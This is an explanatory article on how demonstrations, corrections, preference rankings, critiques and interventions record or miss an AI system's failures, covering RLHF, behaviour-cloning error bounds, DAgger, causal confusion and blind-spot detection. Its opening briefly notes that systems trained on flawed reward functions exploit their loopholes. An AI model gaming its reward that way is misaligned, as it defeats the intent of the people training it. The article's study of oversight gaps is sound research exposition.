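# What Demonstrations, Corrections, Preferences, Critiques and Interventions Reveal and Hide About Where an AI Model Fails

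## Five kinds of human feedback and how a failure can go unrecorded

Human feedback is information that people give an AI system about how it should behave. They demonstrate the task, correct the system's mistakes, rank its outputs, comment on them, or intervene while it runs. Developers rely on this feedback because the alternative is a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and good ones are hard to write. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what the right formula would be for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and note that systems trained on a flawed one can exploit its loopholes. Feedback is also one of the main ways people find out where a system goes wrong, so a failure that never appears in it looks the same as no failure.

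Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A state is the situation the system is in at one step. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the system picks an action in each state. Mathematically, it assigns a probability to every available action. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end. For a robot, the state might be a camera image and the positions of its joints, and the action might be a motor command. For a language model, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the text the model adds.

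The state distribution is how often each state comes up, and it depends on who is acting. If a cautious driver and a reckless one take the same road to work, only the reckless one will spend much time two metres behind a lorry. So feedback gathered while one driver (or policy) is in control describes the states that driver reaches, and may have little to do with the states another reaches.

### The five kinds

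In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the model learns from a record of it. For example, someone guides a robot's arm through loading a dishwasher, or writes the answer a chatbot should give to a customer's question. The person does not react to anything the model did and may never have seen it at work.

In a correction, a person looks at what the model did and supplies something better. For example, she might watch a robot carry a cup along the edge of a table and redraw the path further from the edge, or rewrite a sentence in a language model's contract summary that gets the notice period wrong.

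An intervention happens while the system is still running. For example, a warehouse worker might take the controls when a gripper begins to crush a carton. A language-model agent carries out a task on a computer through a series of commands, and a person might halt it just before it deletes the wrong folder.

In a preference ranking, the person sees two or more outputs and says which is better. The outputs might be two clips of a robot crossing a room, or two replies to the same question.

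A critique describes a fault in words or marks where it occurs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot's owner complaining that it handled the duster badly and could have damaged some delicate glasses. A reader of a model's summary might underline a date and write that the source gives a different one. In the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, "critique" often has a narrower meaning, a good-or-bad verdict on one piece of behaviour, and comments in words fall under a separate heading. The wider sense is more useful for tracing failures because a verdict alone does not identify the fault.

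Corrections and interventions overlap, but Kaufmann and colleagues separate them by timing. A correction comes after the model has acted, and an intervention comes while it is acting. After a correction, the record contains the model's full original trajectory, which can be compared with the improved one. An intervention cuts the trajectory off, so researchers can only estimate what the model would have done next. If the person then takes control, the intervention also yields corrections, because each action they take is a better action for a state the model had reached, or for a nearby one. A plain emergency stop shows only that somebody stopped the system at that moment.

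Robotics researchers do not distinguish corrections from interventions, and perhaps they don't need to. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) defines correction feedback as a person intervening while the robot carries out its task, and *Q-OIL* (2026) describes corrections as people intervening when a robot gets stuck or makes mistakes. The same event can also become other kinds of data. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the robot's software adds two states from each human takeover to the controlling model's next prompt, as a correction to learn from. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) turns takeovers into preferences by treating the person's action as better than the one the robot's policy generates from the same starting state. What the record can reveal about a failure therefore depends on both what the person did and what the engineers chose to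 store.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for using such records to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, called demonstrations, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the developers trained a second network, the learned reward function, to predict which output people would prefer. In the last step, the model answered further prompts without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to score well on the learned reward function. If the demonstrations and rankings missed a failure, the learned reward function may not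 penalise it, and no person judges the outputs in this step. The field now includes a wider set of training methods, covered in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but developers still use human judges. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

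### Four conditions

A failure has to pass four conditions to get into the record, whatever the kind of feedback. They are occurrence, visibility, expression and response.

Occurrence means that the situation arises while somebody is collecting feedback. For InstructGPT, the situations were prompts, mostly in English and mostly from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's test interface. Contractors could not rank responses to a request that nobody typed. Ouyang and colleagues also report that most of the ranked outputs came from models trained on demonstrations, and only some from models that had been through reinforcement learning. A fault that a model develops during reinforcement learning, the last step of training, therefore has fewer chances to appear in data like these.

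Visibility means the person can see what went wrong. An invented reference in a chatbot's answer looks like any other reference until someone tries to find it. If a robot cracks a plate on the side facing away from the camera, the camera shows only the robot putting the plate down.

The judgement the person makes must also be able to express the fault. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which is informative only about how the options differ. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A person compares a path across the rug with one around it and picks the second. That choice shows that the robot should avoid the rug, but it shows nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration in the same room is informative about the goal, since the person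 could have walked anywhere, including to places short of it. But nobody lists the options in a demonstration, so the designers have to assume what the person was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to worse conclusions about what the person wants.

Last, the person has to respond, which depends partly on whether the system requires feedback or leaves it optional. A rater who must choose between two replies before seeing the next pair will give some answer, whereas a user with an optional thumbs-down button usually gives none. That silence is hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that it can count as tacit agreement. Jeon and colleagues also treat doing nothing as a choice, so someone who could switch a robot off but leaves it running has shown a preference for what it was about to do. That inference is sound if the person was watching and knew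 what was coming, but someone who was out of the room would leave the same record.

The chance that one session records a given failure is the product of four probabilities: that the situation arises, that the person can then see the fault, that the form of judgement can express it, and that the person responds. If any of these is near zero, the product is too, so hiring ten times as many raters doesn't help record a fault that their form of judgement can't express.

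### A car that has never met an ambulance

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of this. A car learns skills such as turning and stopping in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it confidently drives on near an ambulance when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, explains that the car may not even have the sensors to tell an ambulance with flashing lights from a big white car.

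A failure region is a set of related states in which the model acts unacceptably. An ambulance behind the car, one at a junction and one coming the other way down a narrow street together make up such a region. This region is also a blind spot, because the model cannot predict the failure from what it represents or was trained on. The formal definition of a blind spot involves different real situations that look identical to the model. A car that brakes too late on ice has a failure region but not a blind spot if its own estimate of its grip predicts the failure.

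Suppose the developers collect demonstrations. A person drives, and the car's software compares each of her actions with the one it would have taken. If no ambulance passes during those hours, the failure goes unrecorded because the situation never occurred. If one does pass, she pulls over, the software would have driven on, and the log records a mismatch. This signal is noisy, since two different actions can both be acceptable and people also pull over for other reasons, such as answering the phone. If the developers only train the car to copy her, without comparing its choice with hers, they have a record of an unexplained stop next to a white vehicle but no sign that the car would have failed.

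With corrections, the car drives itself, and an engineer later reviews the recording and marks what the car should have done. This again reveals the failure only if an ambulance came by during the drive, and the engineer must also be able to recognize it in the recording. If she has video with sound, she can mark where the car should have pulled over. But if the replay shows only the car's own reconstruction of the road, with every vehicle drawn as a box of a certain size and speed, she can't tell the ambulance from other large vehicles any more than the car can.

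With interventions, a safety driver sits behind the wheel. If she hears the siren, takes control and pulls over, the log records both the moment she took over and a correct way to finish. But she has only a few seconds to act, and if she is looking elsewhere or waits to see whether the car will yield by itself, she fails to respond in time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who call this set-up corrections, count any uninterrupted action as acceptable, so the car's failure to yield enters the data as a success, which is worse than leaving it out.

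A preference ranking can miss the failure even when the ambulance is in plain view and the rater is attentive. Suppose she watches two clips of the car meeting an ambulance. Both come from the same policy, so the car drives on in both, and one ride is a little smoother. She picks the smoother one because she has no option for saying that both are wrong. Some interfaces let raters mark a pair as incomparable, but Kaufmann and colleagues report that such pairs are commonly left out of the data, so the failure still goes unrecorded. It gets recorded only if one of the clips happens to show the car pulling over.

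A critique avoids this difficulty because the reviewer can write that the car should have made way for the ambulance. That records the failure and names its cause, which has to be inferred from the other four kinds of feedback. The failure can still go unrecorded because of a problem earlier or later in the process. If the clip is muted and shows only the road ahead, the reviewer can't tell that an ambulance is coming up behind. The problem can also be in the response, when a reviewer faced with an empty comment box complains about some harsh braking at the start and considers the job done.

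Another advantage of words is that they can describe situations that haven't occurred. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback on behaviour that the person has observed from feedback on hypothetical cases, and a person can give a rule such as "pull over for ambulances" without seeing an ambulance or a drive. A team can also borrow an ambulance and stage a demonstration, so neither method requires waiting for the situation to arise. But both require someone to think of ambulances, which the people who built the simulator failed to do.

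### Failures people know about and failures they do not

Suppose an ambulance does pass and the safety driver takes over. The failure is now known but not fixed. The car still cannot tell an ambulance from a white van, so what it perceives as the same situation has now been labeled acceptable many times and unacceptable once. Training it to pull over beside every large white vehicle would create a new problem. But people can only respond to a failure they have noticed, and now they can add a sensor, have the car ask for help when a vehicle of that shape comes close, or keep it off some roads until it improves.

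Coverage is the share of failure regions for which the collected feedback contains at least one usable signal. It doesn't measure whether anyone fixed the failures. Each region counts once, however rare it is and however many complaints it has drawn. Researchers can calculate coverage directly only in experiments where they planted the failures themselves, because otherwise nobody has a complete list of regions.

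Developers usually have an average score instead, which is a poor substitute because it weights each failure by how often the situation comes up. In Matheson's example, a car acts correctly nine times out of ten in a situation that sometimes contains an ambulance, so a majority vote over the labels marks that situation as safe. The same problem occurs across a whole system. If region *i* comes up on a share *p* of trips and the car fails in it with probability *f*, the region adds *p* × *f* to the overall failure rate. A good average means the sum of these contributions is small, but it doesn't limit how many regions contribute.

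Suppose a car has fifty separate blind spots, each of which comes up on one trip in 10,000 and always causes a failure. The car fails on 0.5% of trips, so its average score is 99.5%. A test of 1,000 trips should turn up about five failures, most likely from five different blind spots. If the engineers fix all five, the average rises to 99.55%, and the car goes on the road with forty-five blind spots that nobody has seen.

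## Demonstrations leave out the situations experts avoid

A good driver spends almost no time drifting towards the kerb, so hours of recorded good driving contain few examples of steering away from it. A car trained on those recordings can still drift towards the kerb if it makes a small steering error.

The standard way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. Developers record an expert doing the task and store each state with the action the expert took in it. They then train a policy to predict the action from the state, usually by adjusting a neural network until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. Finally, they let the policy act. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that demonstrations can convey things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup.

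The trouble starts when the policy acts, because the states it meets now depend on its own actions and not on the expert's.

### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much this can hurt performance. Suppose a task takes *T* steps, and each step has a penalty of 0 if it goes well and at most 1 if it goes badly. Suppose also that in the states an expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, the policy acts as the expert would, so it is still in states the expert visits. The chance that its first mistake falls on any particular step is therefore at most ε.

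In the worst case, that mistake takes the policy somewhere the expert never went, and every remaining step goes wrong. A first mistake at step 1 costs *T*, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is then at most

ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

which is about half of ε*T*² for a long task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in a simpler form: the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε*T*².

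A policy that is right 99% of the time on a 100-step task has ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100. If a mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the average run would have one bad step. The bound ε*T*² is 100, which is every step in the run, so it guarantees nothing. The worst case, in which every step after the first mistake is also wrong, can be calculated exactly. About 63% of runs contain at least one mistake, and an average of 37 of the 100 steps go wrong. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly triples the average, to 114.

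In many tasks, total loss grows more slowly because the learner can recover from mistakes, as when a car that drifts a little steers back. But Ross and colleagues note that in some problems it does grow with *T*², so nobody can prove a much better general bound from ε alone. To address this, their DAgger algorithm has the expert label states that the learner reaches.

### Why held-out demonstrations miss the problem

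Developers usually check a cloned policy on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings they kept out of training. This estimates ε, but it can't show what happens after the policy makes a mistake, because the held-out recordings come from the same expert, who didn't make that mistake.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) measured how much this matters on a cheap robot arm that had to pick out a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, scored them on 25 held-out ones, and ran 930 trials on the real arm. Policies using one version of a type called Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of their trials, the arm never left its rest position. The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this failure, because the demonstrator always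 moved the arm.

Part of that contrast arises because Cowling scored some types over longer stretches of predicted actions than others, and errors grow as predictions reach further ahead. Two pretrained robot models, SmolVLA and π0.5, allow a fairer comparison. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost the same, 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from SmolVLA failing to start. In trials where the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%. Cowling also trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The held-out errors differed by about 1%, but the four versions started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials.

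These results come from one task on one arm, but *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, found a similar mismatch in simulation. In training with 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, but at that point the policy never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%. Across five dataset sizes, the policies' action errors were all between 22 and 24 mm, while their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

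### What later theory changed

The ε*T*² bound was long a standard argument against behaviour cloning for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is often too pessimistic. They look at the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of the error rate per step. Suppose developers train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy by log(1/*p*) when it gave probability *p* to the expert's action. That chance then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, and need not grow with the length of the run. A departure can cost no more than *R*, the largest total reward a run can earn. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the expected shortfall is at most

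8*R* × log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among.

The formula has no *T* in it. If a run simply succeeds or fails, *R* is 1, and a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T*, and the shortfall grows in proportion to *T*, not *T*². This assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most do. Otherwise |Π| grows with *T*. The older result still holds for a given ε, but a shortfall of ε*T*² requires mistakes to be spread thinly over many runs, so that a large share of long runs contain a mistake. Training this way on enough demonstrations prevents that. Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the shortfall didn't grow with task length.

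The guarantee also assumes that at least one policy available to the learner matches the expert. This assumption fails for the car that cannot tell an ambulance from a white van, because no rule based on what the car perceives can match the driver's behaviour. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that this mismatch can occur in robotics and driving when the human demonstrator senses more than the robot does.

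Robots are harder because their actions are continuous. A car will never turn its wheel by exactly the same angle as the expert, whereas a language model can choose exactly the same word as a person. If any difference counts as an error, the car makes one at every step, so Foster and colleagues' argument gives no useful guarantee. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these small differences can grow exponentially. In their worst case, the policy's error when it runs exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power *T*, the number of steps, up to a ceiling, which gives a factor of about 130 for 100 steps.

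This can happen even in a stable system, one in which disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two possible systems that the learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. Steering that keeps one system steady makes the other swing further and further, and the learner must choose a policy without knowing which system it is in.

The result covers smooth policies that choose each action from the current state alone, with either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that policies can avoid the exponential growth in their construction by committing to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking. Sufficiently spread-out expert data also helps. But if the system is unstable, like a pole balanced on end, no method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Rounding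 actions to a fixed set doesn't remove the dependence on length either. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that rounding adds its own error, which grows with the length of the task and remains however many demonstrations there are.

So the old worry about long tasks has become weaker for text and, without precautions such as chunking, stronger for motor control.

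### Copying the wrong cue

The robot arms that stayed motionless in Cowling's trials probably learned to do so from the demonstrations. The recordings began with a pause before the demonstrator moved, so they often paired an arm at rest with the action of staying at rest. When Cowling cut out the pauses and retrained four of the Diffusion Policy models, their successes rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70.

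De Haan and colleagues described the general problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A policy is causally confused when it relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action instead of on what causes it. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot can grasp the cup by looking for the bowl, but this stops working when somebody moves the bowl.

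The same thing happens in driving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes the inertia problem, in which a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A driver at a red light waits because of the light, but for most of the wait her speed of zero predicts her next action just as well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that see several past observations and learn to repeat the expert's previous action. People usually keep doing what they were just doing, so such a policy can do well on held-out demonstrations.

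To separate the cue from the cause, developers need states in which the two imply different actions, such as a car standing still at a green light. Competent drivers are rarely in that state for long, so more recordings of them mostly add more red lights. De Haan and colleagues' remedy, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains it, is to train policies for many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then run experiments in the environment to find the right one. Their 2019 paper validated this only in simplified synthetic settings.

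The problem remains open. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each known case has needed either its own fix or the general but expensive remedy of asking the expert for labels while the policy runs, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Some researchers reject the name and attribute the failures to the shift in states, but the practical difficulty is the same. More data doesn't always help. In one design the paper analyses, part of the network can reproduce a term of its training target exactly by copying its input, so the shortcut solves the imitation problem perfectly.

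### Facts the model does not know

People who write demonstrations for a language model answer from their own knowledge. Suppose a contractor writes that a small museum in her home town opened in 1974. This example teaches the model to use what it has learned if the date came up in its earlier training, and to make up a plausible year if it didn't. The data look the same in either case, because the contractor wrote her answer without seeing what the model would have said.

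Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples were questions with short factual answers, and the researchers varied the share whose facts were new to the model. The models learned new facts significantly more slowly than facts that agreed with what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, rose linearly.

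*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later experiments on how this happens. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar facts in its fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kang's result suggests that a demonstrator could reduce the harm by writing "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions. But writing answers won't show her which questions are unfamiliar to this particular model, so somebody has to question the model first.

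Demonstrations for language models also contain ordinary slips, whether a person or another model wrote them. Foster and colleagues' guarantee is about matching the expert, slips included, while Sriraman and colleagues study how to match the expert without the slips. They prove that once the expert slips about once per run or more, learning from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With a 2% chance of a slip at each of 200 steps, for example, fewer than one recording in fifty has no slips. If the learner can instead ask the same error-prone expert about the learner's own attempts, the number grows only polynomially. In their experiments on modular addition and school-level mathematics problems, asking the expert clearly beat cloning when the expert was noisy and did about as well when it was not.

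### Larger and less perfect sets of demonstrations

Collecting more demonstrations, from more people and places, helps because sooner or later somebody will drift towards the kerb, but large improvements can take far more data. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot model's average score rose from 0.28 without pretraining to 0.47 with 100,000 varied demonstrations and 0.58 with a million. The last tenfold increase removed only about a fifth of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1. If that trend continued, halving the gap that is left would take close to a thousand times as much data.

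Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, trained a policy for a simulated housework contest on 20,000 demonstrations totaling about 1,950 hours. On average, it met 39% of a task's goal conditions. Such a result can also reflect how the policy was trained, not only gaps in the demonstrations. On 50 tasks whose demonstrations had not changed since the previous year's contest, the team's score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 after they worked mostly on making training longer and more efficient.

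The content of demonstrations may matter more than their number. Most robot datasets are heavily skewed towards successful expert runs, and their makers often discard failed runs, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found that only 3.68% of episodes showed the robot recovering from a bad position.

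Hu and colleagues then collected recoveries on purpose. Operators watched a trained policy, took over when it seemed about to fail, moved the robot back to a familiar position, and completed the step from there. These recordings are therefore interventions rather than demonstrations. With a total of five hours of data, the robot hung a shirt successfully in 78.3% of trials. An earlier project had reached 75% with 5,345 ordinary demonstrations, or about 89 hours. The two projects used similar but not identical robots and tasks, so the comparison from Hu and colleagues' own laboratory is more reliable. There, their method was at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations.

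*RePO-VLA* (2026) also found that the amount of recovery data matters. In tests on two-armed robots with 200 expert demonstrations and 50 recovery episodes per task, the full method beat π0.5 but did not consistently beat its own first training phase. On two of the tasks, with four times as much recovery data, it beat π0.5 by 45 percentage points in normal conditions and 55 when the experimenters disturbed the robot. Some of that gain comes from the new training method rather than the data.

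Recoveries take a lot of work to record because somebody has to cause a meaningful failure, check it, steer the robot out of it and reset the equipment, often repeatedly (*EgoRecovery*, 2026). The recordings can also include behaviour the policy shouldn't learn. If a person knocks over a cup to show how to pick it up, a policy that clones the whole recording also learns to knock over cups. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) warns that adding failed runs without careful selection can destabilise training. Hu and colleagues avoid this by training on only the human's part of an interrupted run.

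An easier way to get imperfect demonstrations is to add a small random error to each of the expert's commands while recording the command the expert intended. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method. The data then shows how the expert recovers from states slightly off the usual path, and the policy never learns to copy the random errors. Developers keep some runs undisturbed, because training only on disturbed ones leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Zhang and colleagues prove that this mix prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system responds smoothly and the expert can recover from small disturbances. On a simulated running robot, the method did about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly.

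They conclude that, in these conditions, nobody needs to query the expert about the learner's own mistakes. Hu and colleagues are more sceptical of demonstrations prepared in advance, and argue that failures people stage may not resemble those a policy makes. Both could be right, since random disturbances produce small slips near the expert's path, whereas Hu and colleagues' robot sometimes failed to scoop up a burger with a spatula and had to go back and retry. Neither method helps with a situation that never arises during collection. For example, random nudges to the steering will take a car towards the kerb, but they don't affect whether an ambulance comes up behind it.

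## Corrections label the model's own mistakes but can stop short of the worst states

Developers can let the policy act and have an expert say what it should have done in the states it reached, instead of disturbing the expert's runs. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm by Ross and colleagues mentioned earlier, does this in rounds. The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In each later round, the current policy performs the task, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in every state it reached. The developers add these labels to the earlier ones and train a new policy on all of them. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

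In the simplest version, the expert's labels don't affect the run in progress, so the policy's mistakes go uncorrected and she labels whatever follows from them.

### Why the learner's own states help

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person supplied the correct steering for each image. The track floats in space, and a policy trained only on the person's own laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it learned from, because most of them were very similar. DAgger added about 1,000 labeled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

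In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a policy cloned from it often ended up pressed against an obstacle and had no data on how to get past it from there. Under DAgger, the early policies also got stuck, but the expert labeled those states and later policies learned to get unstuck.

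A learner's own states can be repetitive, though. In the early rounds, Mario spent a lot of time stuck in the same place, which filled the data with near-copies of one failure. When the expert took some of the actions in those rounds, Mario travelled slightly further under the final policy, 3,030 units per stage against 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest this was because the expert freed Mario, which made the data more varied.

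The theoretical gain comes from measuring errors in the states the policy itself reaches. For cloning, ε was the error rate in the expert's states, and the worst-case extra cost was ε*T*². Now let ε be the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert in the states the policy reaches. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately after it.

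Imagine that the policy acts for some number of steps and the expert finishes the run. If the policy acts for one step longer before the handover, the expected cost rises by at most *u* times the chance that it disagrees with the expert at that step. Adding up these increases over all *T* steps gives

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + *uT*ε

With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the extra cost is at most 3 if an expert can always recover from a mistake within three bad steps, compared with a bound of 100 for cloning. But *u* is small only where recovery is possible. If one wrong turn takes a car over a cliff, every remaining step is bad, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

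DAgger also has to achieve a small ε. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one policy's error rate on the states it reaches is close to ε*ₙ*, the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds combined. The proof requires a learning method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy, which is guaranteed for some simple models but not for neural networks in general. For the proof to guarantee a small error, some available policy must also do well on all those states.

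### Mapping blind spots from a teacher's labels

No available policy does well if the learner lacks information it needs, as with the car that can't tell an ambulance from a white van. In their 2018 study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore left the policy as it was and used feedback to train a second model that predicts where the policy's blind spots are, so that the agent can ask for help there. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiments. The researchers planted the blind spots themselves, so they could measure how many each kind of feedback revealed.

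Their definition separates the real state from the agent's observation of it, since several real states can produce the same observation. Let π(*o*) be the action the policy takes on observation *o*. Let *A*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if action *a* is unacceptable in real state *s*, and 0 if it is acceptable. Then *o* is a blind spot if

*A*(*s*, π(*o*)) = 1 for at least one real state *s* that produces *o*

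A single ambulance is enough, however many harmless vans look the same to the car.

The labels are noisy in two ways. State representation noise arises because the teacher judges real states, while the agent can only attach each judgement to an observation, which may cover several states. A single "unacceptable" judgement proves that the observation is a blind spot, but even many "acceptable" ones don't prove that it is safe, because an ambulance may not have appeared yet. Action mismatch noise arises when the teacher gives no judgement, because harmless differences between her action and the agent's then cause false alarms.

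Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways of collecting labels. In two of them, the teacher demonstrates the task and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. The agent either keeps these raw mismatches or asks the teacher to judge whether the agent's action would have been acceptable in each case. With corrections, the agent acts, and the teacher stops any unacceptable action and supplies a better one. Because this happens during the run, it is also an intervention. The last two are baselines in which a program picks states at random, and the agent gets either a verdict on its action or only the teacher's action.

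The Dawid-Skene algorithm then combines the labels for each observation. It first averages them to get a rough guess at which observations are blind spots. It uses that guess to estimate how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of observations are blind spots, and that a blind spot receives an "unacceptable" verdict 40% of the time. After one "acceptable" verdict, the probability that an observation is a blind spot is 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9), or about 6%. After five, it is about 0.9%. A single "unacceptable" verdict raises the probability to 100%. When the labels are raw mismatches, the algorithm must also estimate how often safe observations trigger false alarms.

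Finally, a classifier trained on the combined labels predicts blind spots among observations the agent hasn't encountered. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as the large white shape of an ambulance.

### What each kind of feedback found

The experiments used two small games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It trains in a version where all fruit is good. In the test version, some fruit on the right of the screen is bad and the agent should avoid it, but it can't tell which fruit is bad. The agent loses 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit. In Flappy Bird, the agent flies a bird between pipes and has learned to fly high and then swoop down. In the test version, some pipes are copper, but again the agent can't tell which. It loses 100 points for flying high near a low copper pipe.

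The teacher was a program that knew the best action in every real state. A strict version accepted only that action. A lenient version rejected only the most serious mistakes, the worst 5% in Catcher and the worst 30% in Flappy Bird. The table gives F1 scores for Catcher. F1 combines the share of flagged observations that were real blind spots with the share of real blind spots that the model flagged, and a perfect score is 1. "Seen" observations came up during feedback, and "unseen" ones did not.

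| Feedback in Catcher | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, verdicts | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, raw mismatches | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed mismatches | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, raw mismatches | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

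The choice of states mattered far more than the quality of the labels. With the strict teacher, even raw mismatches scored 0.997 on random states, while direct verdicts on the agent's own actions scored 0.478 on states from corrections. Random sampling isn't practical on the road, since nobody can drop a car into arbitrary traffic situations. It is possible in a simulator, but only for situations that someone has included.

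With the strict teacher, corrections did no better than demonstrations. She stops the agent the first time it departs from the best action, so it never gets far from the path she would have taken. The lenient teacher steps in only when an action is dangerous, so the agent gets closer to the bad fruit and the labels cover more of the states where it fails. With her, corrections scored 0.636, compared with 0.084 and 0.209 for the two kinds of demonstration. The strict and lenient scores are not directly comparable, because a stricter teacher also makes more observations count as blind spots.

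Ramakrishnan and colleagues then let the agent play with its map of blind spots, asking the teacher for the best action whenever it reached a flagged observation. These are the results for Flappy Bird:

| Agent in Flappy Bird | Strict: reward | Strict: queries | Lenient: reward | Lenient: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
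| Demonstrations, reviewed mismatches | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, raw mismatches | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

Of the learned maps, the one trained on corrections did best with either teacher. With the lenient teacher, the agent using it also asked fewer questions than the agent using the map trained on raw mismatches. But it scored far below an agent that always asks, so its map still missed states where mistakes lower the score a lot.

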